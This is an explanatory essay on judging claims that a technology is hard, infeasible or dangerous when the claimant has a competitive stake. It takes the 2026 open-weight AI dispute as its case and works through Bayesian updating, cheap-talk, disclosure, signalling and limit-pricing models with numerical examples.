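# How to weigh claims that a technology is hard, dangerous or infeasible when the claimant has a competitive stake

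## Claims of difficulty and danger, and why the claimant's interest matters

Companies often tell governments, investors and rivals that a technology is impossible to build, very hard to build, or too dangerous to be widely available, and they often stand to gain if people believe them. In a typical case from July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Anthropic sells access to closed models. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed the ban and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.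 He conceded that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics, among them the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of invoking safety to protect its business. Anthropic had just declined to sign an open letter defending open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories argued that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. They had stakes of their own, which the journalist 吕 (2026) described in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, a Chinese-language article on the letter. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta gives models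 away, which lowers the prices that closed rivals can charge. Venture investors back start-ups that cannot afford to train large models themselves. An official deciding how risky open weights are could not settle the question by asking who would profit from the answer, because someone stood to profit either way.

### The claims and the stakes

A *difficulty claim* is a statement that something is hard or costly to achieve. Amodei made one when he wrote that defending against engineered pandemic viruses would take several years even in the best case. An *infeasibility claim* is a statement that something cannot be done at all, or cannot be done by a given date or within a given budget. In the same post, he wrote that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without US chips. A *danger claim* is a statement that a product or capability would cause serious harm if someone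 built, sold or released it. The warning about open weights is an example.

Some of these claims are easier to test than others. A rival can refute a claim of infeasibility by building the technology. A claim of difficulty is harder to refute, because the claimant can reply that the rival succeeded only at great expense. A claim of danger may never be tested if the audience believes it and keeps the product off the market.

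A claimant has a *competitive stake* when it would gain or lose, relative to its rivals, depending on whether the audience believes the claim. A rule that costs every firm money can still leave the claimant better off if it costs the others more. Often the claimant is an *incumbent*, a firm already established in a market, and the firm that would suffer is an *entrant*, one trying to get in. The incumbents in AI are mostly *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable models. The entrant that set off the July dispute was the developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that, as Axios reported, approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when firms steer regulation towards their own interests. Danger claims may lead to it, since the rules they prompt can also make it harder for entrants to get in.

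### A motive does not make a claim false

Rejecting a claim because of its source, without looking at its content, is the genetic fallacy. The version that concerns companies is the argument from self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners who produce studies showing that their pollution is within legal limits. People may dismiss the studies as self-serving even though they may be sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the same mistake the vested interest fallacy, and illustrates it with a lobbyist who urges people to vote for the candidate who pays her. Whether her advice is good depends on the candidate's qualifications, which her salary doesn't change.

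A claim can therefore serve the claimant's interest and still be correct. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reviewed Anthropic's position and found its cybersecurity concerns credible, while noting that restricted access to models may favour large AI companies. A firm's stake can also be a good reason not to let it set the rules, even if one accepts its warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but did not want the head of a company that was winning the AI race and preparing to go public to decide how fast the race should go.

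Still, a voter who knows nothing about the candidate except what Samantha says should trust her word less after learning who pays her. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes how research on argument has moved towards this view. The older tradition held that arguments should be judged on their content alone and treated any appeal to the source as a fallacy. More recent work, which treats belief as a matter of probability, finds that facts about the source often count as evidence.

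The two positions are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the hearer can check the claim. Nobody has to trust Amodei on whether a developer can recall released weights, because anyone can check the reasoning, and the signatories of the rival letter agree with him. But claims about technology often rest on internal test results, engineering costs or unreleased products that outsiders cannot see. The hearer then has only the firm's word and needs a way to decide how much to trust it.

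### How much a stake should discount a claim

Probability theory supplies a rule. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out how new evidence changes them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a statement is the probability that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false.

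Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new product is dangerous. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A neutral expert would call the product dangerous 90% of the time if it is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is harmless, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If the expert calls it dangerous, the odds rise to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%.

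The same warning is weaker evidence when it comes from a firm that would profit from alarm. This firm, too, would call the product dangerous 90% of the time if it is dangerous, but would also do so 60% of the time if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability from 20% to only 27%.

The warning should still make the regulator slightly more confident that the product is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general principle that evidence supports a hypothesis if and only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the firm would warn of danger whatever the facts, the ratio of these two probabilities is 1 and the regulator stays at 20%. Going below 20% would mean treating the warning as a sign of safety, which makes sense only if the firm warns more often about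 harmless products than about harmful ones. That could be true, for instance if the firm keeps quiet about dangers in its own products, but this further assumption needs its own evidence.

If the same firm says the product is not dangerous, the probability of danger falls to about 6%. The firm would say this 10% of the time if the product were dangerous and 40% of the time if it were harmless, a ratio of 0.25, which lowers the odds to about 0.06. The reassurance divides the odds by four, whereas the warning multiplied them by only one and a half. The reassurance is stronger evidence because it is a *statement against interest*, one that harms the speaker if people believe it. Both sides made such statements in the July dispute. The defenders of open weights wrote that these models "carry real and distinct risks", and Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Such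 concessions deserve more weight than either side's main claim, though a practised advocate will also make small ones to look fair.

A claimant's interest can equally favour saying that something is safe. Fortune (2026) quoted Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, as writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", and Nvidia sells more chips if governments agree. In the reverse of the earlier example, a firm that profits from reassurance says "not dangerous" 90% of the time if the product is harmless and 60% of the time if it is dangerous. Its reassurance lowers the regulator's estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to only 14%, whereas the neutral expert's would have lowered it to 3%. A warning from this firm would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. Claims that something is easy should be weighed the same way, for example when they come from an entrant raising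 money to do it.

The 60% is a guess, since nobody has measured how often AI companies sound false alarms, and the result depends heavily on it. At 30%, the firm's warning would bring the regulator's estimate to 43%, and at 80%, to 22%. Adding signatories does not help much either. Five firms with a ratio of 1.5 each would together count for nearly as much as the neutral expert, but only if their errors were independent, and firms that share a stake tend to be wrong together.

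### Four explanations for a convenient claim

A firm may be lying. Its executives do not believe the claim and make it for the gain.

Claimants may also come to believe a claim because believing it benefits them. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions where organisers assign speakers at random to one side of a motion, so prior conviction could not explain differences in belief between the two sides. After only fifteen minutes to prepare, debaters came to hold factual beliefs that suited their assigned side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accuracy was increased tenfold. Executives differ from student debaters, but they may argue one view of a technology for years with a great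 deal of money at stake, and it would be surprising if they were immune.

A claimant can also mislead using only true statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who defends buying a company computer because it will arrive quickly and costs much less than budgeted. He leaves out that the seller was his brother-in-law, who charged 30% more than others would have, and that an unbiased comparison of ten similar machines ranked it near the bottom. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models this kind of selective reporting on the scale of an industry. Scientists in the model run honest experiments, some of which point the wrong way by chance, and a propagandist passes only the favourable ones on to policymakers. The policymakers can end up believing something false even though nobody faked a result. The industry doesn't even have to fund its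 own research, at least when the evidence is probabilistic. In the model, "fair" reporting by journalists did not improve policymakers' beliefs and sometimes made them worse. The paper calls the method the Tobacco Strategy, after an industry that had an interest in claiming its product was safe.

The remaining possibility is that the firm has a stake but would give the same warning even if it stood to lose by it. This is more plausible when people without that stake say similar things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 international experts on 24 risks from AI. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them. A panel that size is unlikely to share one competitive stake, whatever interests its members have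 individually. Company staff are a less clear case. Willison (2026) noted that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July. They signed as individuals, but they are paid by the firms whose stake is in question.

These four can look alike from outside, and much of the argument about AI companies is over which one is at work. A hearer deciding what to believe often doesn't need to know, because the odds rule uses only how often firms in this position make the claim when it is true and how often they make it when it is false. If sixty in a hundred would call a harmless product dangerous, the regulator's figure is still 27% whether those sixty are lying, have convinced themselves, or have quoted only the alarming test results. Proof that Amodei is sincere would rule out a lie but not the other sources of error.

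The right response depends on why a firm's claim favors its interests. Penalties for false statements may deter lying but will not correct a sincere mistake. Checking each statement exposes lies but misses selective reporting, which can be addressed by asking the firm for all its results.

### Who is listening

The size of a stake depends on the audience, and a public claim usually reaches several at once.

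| Audience | How the claimant can gain if they believe it | How it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | They drop or postpone a project that sounds too hard | They learn that the goal is worth pursuing |
| Regulators | They restrict competing products, or relax a standard that sounds infeasible | They restrict the claimant's own product |
| Investors | Difficulty suggests few competitors, and danger suggests a powerful product | They fear lawsuits, bans and delays |
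| Customers | They distrust a cheaper substitute | They avoid the whole category, or resent the limits on it |
| Recruits | People who take the problem seriously want to work on it | People who think the claim self-serving go elsewhere |

Critics who point to a motive usually have only one row of this table in mind. For Anthropic, that row was regulators, where the company did have something to gain. Yet Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that its positions had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners as it approached a stock-market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models and, like Anthropic, did not sign the open letter at first, but they signed within days. Their decision shows that a closed-model business was not enough on its own to make a company refuse to sign, though it does not show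 that Anthropic was right about open weights. Anyone who attributes Anthropic's warning to that business has to explain why its two biggest closed-model rivals chose differently.

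## When a biased expert can be believed

To apply the odds rule, a hearer has to estimate how often a firm with a stake would make its claim if the claim were false. Economists have tried to derive that frequency from the firm's incentives. In their models, an informed *sender* tells a *receiver* something, the receiver acts on it, and the two want different things. Economists then look for an *equilibrium*, in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour. How much the receiver can learn depends on how much the two sides' interests differ and on what, if anything, backs up the sender's claim.

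### How much cheap talk can convey

A claim is *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the hearer cannot verify it. Much of what companies tell governments about unreleased products comes close to this. Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing. *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017), a set of lecture notes on game theory, gives the example of villagers who each decide whether to join a hunt that succeeds only if everyone comes. For some of them, hunting is not worth the effort, and the others don't know which ones. Without talk, nobody hunts. If each villager first announces yes or no, the willing say yes, the unwilling gain nothing by lying, and the villagers hunt whenever everyone has said yes.

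Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk between parties who want different things can still carry information, but only in coarse form. The sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which one the truth lies in.

Suppose a firm knows how dangerous a type of product is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator chooses how strict a rule to impose, on the same scale, and wants the strictness to match the danger. The firm wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants, because the rule would burden its rivals more than itself. It does not want the strictest rule regardless of the danger, because it would have to follow the rule too.

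The regulator cannot rely on exact reports here. If it believed the firm's figures, a firm that knew the danger to be 0.5 would report 0.6. If it expected this and subtracted 0.1, the firm would report 0.7, and so on up to the top of the scale. A vague report can be credible because the firm can then exaggerate only by a large amount. If the firm can say only "low" or "high", saying "high" about a nearly harmless product brings a rule far stricter than even the firm wants.

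Let s be the true danger, a the strictness of the rule and b the firm's bias. The regulator's loss is (a − s)² and the firm's is (a − s − b)², so the regulator would choose a = s and the firm would choose a = s + b. The firm says "low" when s is below some cutoff c, and "high" when it is above.

1. After "low", the regulator knows only that s lies between 0 and c. Its best response is the midpoint, c/2. After "high", its best response is (1 + c)/2.
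2. A firm exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, or it would move the cutoff. Its preferred strictness, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses: c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + ¼.
3. Solving for the cutoff gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the regulator responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A firm at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from both responses. A firm at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low".

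A third word would not help. Dean derives the general rule that each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1, three intervals would have lengths w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if w is zero. In general, p messages are possible only if the lowest interval has a positive length:

1/p − 2b(p − 1) > 0

For two messages, this requires a bias below 0.25. At 0.25 the cutoff falls to zero, so the firm says "high" whatever it knows and the regulator learns nothing. The table gives the largest possible number of messages for several biases. The last column shows the share of the regulator's expected loss that the messages remove, compared with deciding without them.

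| Bias b | Most messages possible | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

With a bias of 0.1, "low" means that the danger is between 0 and 0.3, while "high" means only that it is between 0.3 and 1. The regulator would choose a rule of 0.5 if it knew nothing about the danger. It moves to 0.15 after hearing "low" but only to 0.65 after hearing "high". A statement against interest also carried more weight in the odds example, but there the result came from assumed frequencies, and here it follows from the firm's incentives.

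The bias in this model is the gap between what the two sides would want if both knew the facts. A firm can have billions at stake and still have a small bias, for example if an accident caused by lax rules would ruin its whole industry. A firm that would want its rivals banned whatever the facts has a bias so large that its warnings carry no information. A useful question about any company is therefore whether it would want a different policy if the facts were different. The firm's bias also hurts the firm itself. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides expect to do better in the equilibrium with the most messages.

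The theory does not guarantee the best equilibrium. Dean notes that there is always another in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores the message. The words also have no fixed meaning, and Dean remarks that the names of football teams would work just as well. "Extremely dangerous" means only what hearers have learned to infer from when firms in that position use it. The derivation also assumes that the regulator knows b exactly and that the firm knows this.

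### Advice against the adviser's leaning

Calvert (1985) argued in *The value of biased information* that a rational decision maker may do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one, particularly if the adviser already leans the same way as the decision maker. He noted that this result does not depend on biased advice being easier to get. Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explaining that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

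Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous and will restrict it only if that chance exceeds 50%. A neutral but fallible adviser calls the product dangerous 70% of the time if it is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is harmless. A warning raises the regulator's estimate to 37%, and a reassurance lowers it to 10%. The regulator approves the product either way, so the advice is useless.

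Another adviser wants the product approved and will call it dangerous only when the evidence is overwhelming. That happens 30% of the time if the product is dangerous and 2% of the time if it is harmless. This adviser's warning raises the chance that the product is dangerous from 20% to 79%, and the regulator restricts it. Such warnings come in about 8% of cases, and the usual reassurance lowers the chance only slightly, to 15%, but this is the only one of the two advisers who can change the decision.

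Let O be the regulator's odds before the advice, L the likelihood ratio of the report, and T the odds above which the regulator restricts the product. A report changes the decision only if O and O × L lie on different sides of T. A neutral adviser divides the evidence evenly between the two answers, so neither has an extreme L. A biased adviser gives the expected answer when the evidence is weak, whichever way it points, and gives the unexpected answer only when strong evidence supports it.

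Conversely, a regulator who starts out 80% sure that a product is dangerous, and is inclined to restrict it, learns most from an adviser known for raising alarms. If that adviser calls a product harmless 30% of the time when it is harmless and only 2% of the time when it is dangerous, hearing "harmless" lowers the regulator's estimate to 21%. Hearing it from the neutral adviser would lower the estimate only to 63%, still above the threshold.

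All this requires the hearer to know which way the adviser is biased. That can be hard to tell when a company warns about its own product, since regulators and investors may react in opposite ways. The warning deserves the extra weight only if the company expects the warning to hurt it on balance.

When governments choose whom to consult about a technology, companies often know more than academics but have more to gain from a particular answer. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyses a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a biased but better informed one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to drop the aligned adviser, because the informed one is more likely to stay truthful when consulted alone. The leader should replace the informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

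### Evidence a firm can withhold but cannot fake

A firm can sometimes prove what it says with a product demonstration or a test that others can repeat. Economists call this *verifiable disclosure*, meaning that the firm can hide evidence but cannot misreport it. Its audience can then learn far more than from claims that can't be checked, even if the firm is extremely biased.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a salesman who earns a commission on every unit sold and can show or conceal each piece of data he holds about the product's quality. If quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and no salesman discloses anything, buyers assume the average, 50. Every salesman with a product better than 50 then gains by proving it. Once those salesmen disclose, buyers take silence to mean a quality between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so every salesman with a product above 25 has reason to disclose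 too. The same reasoning lowers the figure to 12.5 and so on, until only the salesman with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this *unravelling*.

In Milgrom's short proof, x is the salesman's data, r(x) is the report, and E[quality | …] is the buyer's estimate of quality given what the buyer has seen.

1. The salesman can always show everything, and will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high. So E[quality | r(x)] ≥ E[quality | x] for every x.
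2. Averaged over all possible x, both sides equal the average quality of all products, because a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy cannot be wrong on average.
3. If the left side were larger for some x, its average would be larger too. So the two sides are equal for every x, and the salesman hides nothing that matters.

The buyer brings this about through what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", treating anything the salesman withholds as unfavourable. The same skepticism applies to vague statements. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it does not exceed it by much. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

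When a company withholds test results that it could easily share, the hearer should count this against the company's claim. If the company says that a rival's technology is dangerous, the hearer should infer that the tests found little evidence of danger, and if it says that its own product is safe, that the tests went badly.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. An official who receives three alarming test results from a firm can make the same inference, but only if the official knows how many tests the firm ran. If it ran twenty, the other seventeen results were probably no more alarming than the mildest of the three.

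The argument assumes that the buyer knows what the salesman wants. It also assumes, as Milgrom acknowledges, that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". But a listener often cannot tell whether a firm has run the relevant test. A silent firm may simply have no results, so a firm with bad results can stay silent without revealing that it has them.

Unravelling also breaks down when disclosure is costly, an extension that Milgrom left open. Suppose the strength of a firm's evidence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the firm gains by whatever strength the hearer attributes to it, and disclosure costs d. If firms with evidence weaker than t stay silent, hearers credit silence with the average, t/2. A firm exactly at t must gain equally from both choices:

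t − d = t/2, so t = 2d

If disclosure costs 0.2, every firm with evidence weaker than 0.4 stays silent, and the average strength of the silent firms' evidence is 0.2. A hearer who assumed the worst would be too harsh on most of them. If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, no firm discloses, and the hearer learns nothing from silence.

Technology companies often have good reasons not to disclose their evidence. To prove that a process is hard, an engineer may have to reveal how far the company has got and which approaches failed, which is valuable information to rivals. Proving that a technology is dangerous can itself create danger. If a laboratory published the steps by which its product could help someone make a weapon, it would prove its claim, but readers could follow the steps. The more truth there is in such a claim, the more harm disclosure would do, so a firm with strong evidence will keep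 quiet, as will a firm with none.

A firm with weak evidence can make the same excuse. Whether to accept it depends on whether the firm can avoid the harm of disclosure, for instance by showing the material in confidence to a government laboratory or an independent expert. If the firm refuses such an offer without some other good reason, Milgrom's argument applies again and its silence counts against the claim.

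### When rivals bring out the truth

Courts rely on opposing lawyers to bring out evidence that each side alone would hide. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985; final version 1986) examined when this method works for other decision makers who depend on verifiable information. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what evidence could exist and what the parties want may not need competing parties, because scepticism towards a single party is enough. A decision maker without that knowledge cannot generally rely on competition alone, but can still reach the right decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

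The reason is that someone always gains by revealing missing evidence that would change the rule. Suppose one firm wants the strictest possible rule and another wants the laxest. Both hold all the evidence, and a regulator who saw all of it would choose strictness a*. If partial evidence leads the regulator to a stricter rule than a*, the second firm can loosen it by revealing the rest. If the rule is laxer than a*, the first firm can tighten it the same way. The regulator must therefore end up at a*, even if it takes all evidence at face value and knows nothing of either firm's bias.

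The two firms must have opposing interests on the particular fact in question, and competing in the same market doesn't guarantee that. Two incumbents may compete for every customer and still both gain if the regulator believes that a new standard is infeasible, so neither will produce evidence that it can be met. In the July dispute over open weights, Anthropic and the signatories of the open letter had opposing interests on how risky such models are, so an official could expect to hear the best evidence on both sides. But nearly all of them gain if governments believe that advanced AI is economically vital, so the dispute was unlikely to produce evidence against that.

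Competition for customers can increase lying. *Trust me* (2022) reports an experiment in which sellers sent buyers messages about the quality of their goods. Sellers with low-quality goods lied more when they faced competition, including those who felt guilty about lying. Buyers did not adjust enough, and their beliefs and purchases were much the same with or without competition. Each seller wanted buyers to think well of their own goods, but none had a reason to expose a rival.

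The second firm must also have the evidence. A rival can dispute a company's reasoning, but it usually can't produce the company's internal test results. When two senders know the same things, even unverifiable claims ("cheap talk") can be enough to reveal the truth. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, list this among the settings in which full disclosure is an equilibrium, since each sender knows that a false report would contradict the other's true one. They also find that consulting sources one after another is never better than consulting them simultaneously, though it can be just as good. A regulator therefore loses nothing by collecting both firms' answers before either has seen the other's.

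Adding another source can do harm when sources lose something by disclosing evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, each source then discloses less when it expects more from the others, and the reader can end up worse off than with fewer sources. This is a reason to be careful with trade secrets and hazardous details, because each of several companies may leave it to another to give up its secrets. If sources instead lose something by concealing or falsifying evidence, each is more honest when it expects the others to be honest.

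### Costly signals

A firm that cannot prove its claim may be able to support it by doing something that would make no sense if the claim were false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) analyzes this for employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. In its example, half-hearted assurances don't help, but applicants can acquire education. Less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer and give up y in money and effort to get y units of education, while more productive ones are worth 2 and give up only y/2. Education does not raise productivity in the example.

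Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant will not get the education if the net wage of 2 − y* is below 1, which requires y* > 1. A more productive applicant will get it if the net wage of 2 − y*/2 is above 1, which requires y* < 2. The employer can tell the two apart only when y* is between 1 and 2.

The same condition applies to any claim. Let G be what the claimant gains if the hearer believes it:

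cost if the claim is true < G < cost if the claim is false

An action that meets this condition is a *costly signal*. If both costs are below G, claimants whose claims are false send the signal too, so it carries no information. If both are above G, nobody sends it. The persuasiveness of an expensive gesture therefore depends on how much more it would have cost a claimant whose claim was false. Spence calls this difference in costs the critical assumption, because without it everyone would invest in the signal in the same way.

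Suppose a company says that its product is safe and promises to pay for any accident, which would cost $100 million. The chance of an accident is 1% if the product is safe and 30% if it is unsafe, so the promise costs the company an average of $1 million if the claim is true and $30 million if it is false. If the company would gain $10 million from the regulator's trust, the promise is worth making only if the product is safe, so the regulator can believe it. If the gain would be $50 million, as it might be in a larger market, the promise is worth making even if the product is unsafe, so it no longer shows that the claim is true.

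A company that calls a type of product dangerous can keep its own version off the market. This costs it less if the claim is true, because lawsuits and accidents would have reduced the profits. But if the product was not ready, or the company lacked the capacity to serve customers, it loses little by holding the product back whether or not the claim is true, so the delay is weak evidence for the claim. Voluntary delays by AI labs raise the same question of whether the lab had a finished product and the capacity to serve customers.

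The absence of a signal is weaker evidence, since signalling can leave an honest claimant worse off. In Spence's example, when the required education level y* is 1.5, a productive applicant earns a wage of 2 minus a signalling cost of 0.75, for a net of 1.25. If nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average productivity, which is above 1.25 unless more than three-quarters of applicants are of the less productive kind. Companies with a good general reputation may therefore reasonably decline to pay for proof.

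The employer in Spence's model hires many people, later sees how productive they are, and keeps only the beliefs that experience confirms, so it does not need to know anyone's motives in advance. Regulators who face a new technology have no such record. They have to estimate the gain and both costs for a single company, often from figures the company supplies.

### When lying has a price

Lying carries no penalty in models of cheap talk and is impossible in models of verifiable disclosure. Most corporate claims fall between the two, since a company that misleads a regulator risks penalties, must work to make the figures look right, and employs people who dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who wants the receiver to believe that the true value is higher than it is. If the true value is t and the sender claims t′, the sender's payoff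 falls by k × C(t′, t), where C grows faster and faster as the claim moves away from the truth, and k is the weight on this loss.

Nearly every sender in this model exaggerates, even though senders lose something by lying. The receiver expects this and discounts the claim, so exaggeration does not deceive on average. But the receiver would discount a truthful claim too, and so would underestimate the truth. An honest firm faces the same problem in an industry where everyone overstates risks. If listeners subtract 0.1 from what such firms report, a firm that has found a danger of 0.5 must report 0.6 for them to believe 0.5.

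Exaggeration also has an upper limit. Senders with high values crowd together on the strongest available claims, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. Senders with low values still make different claims, which lets the receiver work back to the truth. A moderate statement, suitably discounted, can therefore be more informative than an extreme one. "Impossible" and "catastrophic" are at the top of their scales, so a firm with a serious worry may use the same word as a firm with a desperate one.

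In Kartik's model, claims approach the truth as the penalty for lying, k, grows, but become extremely inflated as k nears zero, with more senders making the same highest claims. His example is stock analysts whose employers also do business with the companies under review. They tend to give inflated recommendations, and in the model the inflation shrinks the more their pay depends on accuracy. Penalties for false statements to regulators should also reduce inflation, provided someone eventually finds out the truth.

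Outsiders often cannot check a report against the truth, and the only available benchmark is an internal estimate they do not see. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) models senders who are penalized for departing from such a private benchmark, for instance a score on an internal checklist. Even a small penalty can support an equilibrium in which the receiver learns almost everything, although the reports become more and more inflated. With no penalty, the model reduces to cheap talk. But a sender who sticks closely to a faulty internal score passes on its errors, so a company that faithfully reports a poor risk assessment can still mislead everyone.

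In Kartik's model, the truth is the only thing the sender and receiver don't both know. The receiver knows how much the sender wants to exaggerate and how large a penalty it faces for lying, and needs both to work out how much to subtract from the sender's claim.

### When the hearer misjudges the bias

In the cheap-talk example, a regulator makes mistakes if it trusts a biased firm too much or suspects an honest one too much. Suppose it believes that the firm's bias, b, is 0.1, and responds to "low" with a rule of 0.15 and to "high" with a rule of 0.65. If the firm's real bias is 0.3, it says "high" whenever the danger exceeds 0.1. The average danger when it says "high" is then 0.55, so the rule is too strict by 0.1. If the firm has no bias, it says "high" only when the danger exceeds 0.4. The average danger is then 0.7, so the rule is too lax by 0.05.

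In an experiment on expert advice by Chung and Harbaugh, greater transparency about the experts' incentives could improve communication but did not ensure unbiased advice. Most participants had a limited aversion to lying.

A hearer who is unsure about experts' motives also cannot always make up for it by asking more of them. Thordal-Le Quement models a receiver who consults experts one at a time, at a cost, without knowing which are unbiased and which want the most extreme decision regardless of the facts. A biased expert imitates an unbiased one to get the receiver to stop asking. The receiver can end up worse off when there are more experts to consult or when consulting them costs less. A higher share of unbiased experts can also leave the receiver worse off, because it makes the imitation more convincing.

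## How such claims can keep rivals out

The models of biased advice take the sender's bias as given. Much of an incumbent's bias comes from the effect its claims have on competitors when people believe them. A claim that a technology is difficult can convince an entrant or its investors that a project will fail. A claim that the technology is dangerous can convince a government to adopt a rule that the entrant cannot afford to follow.

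### Discouraging an entrant

An entrant invests if its chance of success times the prize exceeds the cost. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 20, it needs a chance above 20%. An entrant that estimates its chance at 30% expects to gain 10, so it invests. If an incumbent's claim lowers that estimate to 15%, the entrant expects to lose 5 and stays out, even if its first estimate was right.

Suppose an entrant gives a project a 30% chance of success and the incumbent calls it hopeless. By the odds rule, the entrant's estimate falls to 15% only if it thinks the incumbent is about 2.4 times as likely to say this about a project that would fail as about one that would succeed. An entrant that expects to hear "hopeless" in either case stays at 30% and invests. One that starts at 60% would need a ratio of 6 to fall to the break-even point. Claims of difficulty should therefore mainly stop projects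 that were already marginal, or those whose backers forget to consider whether the incumbent would have said the same thing anyway.

An incumbent can also discourage entry by charging less than it otherwise would, which economists call *limit pricing*. *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) explains the low price as a signal. When only the incumbent knows its costs, a low price can show the entrant that they are low. If the entrant already knew those costs, the current price would not affect its decision, because a low price today does not commit the incumbent to a low price after entry.

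In a simple version, customers buy 10 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs the incumbent either 2 or 6 to make. The entrant can compete only against the high-cost incumbent. Without the threat of entry, the low-cost incumbent would charge 6 and earn 16, and the high-cost one would charge 8 and earn 4. Keeping the entrant out is worth 8 in later profits to the high-cost incumbent, and at least as much to the low-cost one.

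1. If the entrant took a price of 6 as proof of low costs, the high-cost incumbent would charge 6 too. It would give up its current profit of 4 to gain 8.
2. The low-cost incumbent therefore charges 5. It earns 3 × 5 = 15, only 1 less than before.
3. At that price the high-cost incumbent would lose 5, which is 9 worse than its usual profit of 4. It does not follow, because the gain is only 8.

A price of 5 is a costly signal that meets the condition in Spence's work, because it costs a low-cost incumbent 1 and a high-cost incumbent 9, and the gain lies in between. The entrant can therefore tell which kind of incumbent it faces, and it enters exactly when it should. In another equilibrium, both kinds of incumbent charge 6, so the entrant learns nothing and may stay out of a market where it could have competed. Roberts and Milgrom found that the probability of entry can be lower than, equal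 to or higher than it would be if the entrant knew everything.

An incumbent loses no money by saying "nobody can match our costs", so an entrant should learn less from that claim than from a price of 5. The entrant can also compare the claim with the price. If an incumbent calls a product ruinously hard to make but earns a large margin on it, entrants have a reason to doubt the claim.

Deception is harder when there are several incumbents. *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1991) models a market where every incumbent has the same knowledge of the industry's costs and the entrant sees all their prices. The incumbents cannot coordinate a deception, and in equilibrium none of them distorts its price. AI has several frontier labs that know roughly what it takes to train a leading model, so an entrant can compare one lab's claim of difficulty with how the others behave. The entrant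 cannot make this comparison when only one lab has tried something.

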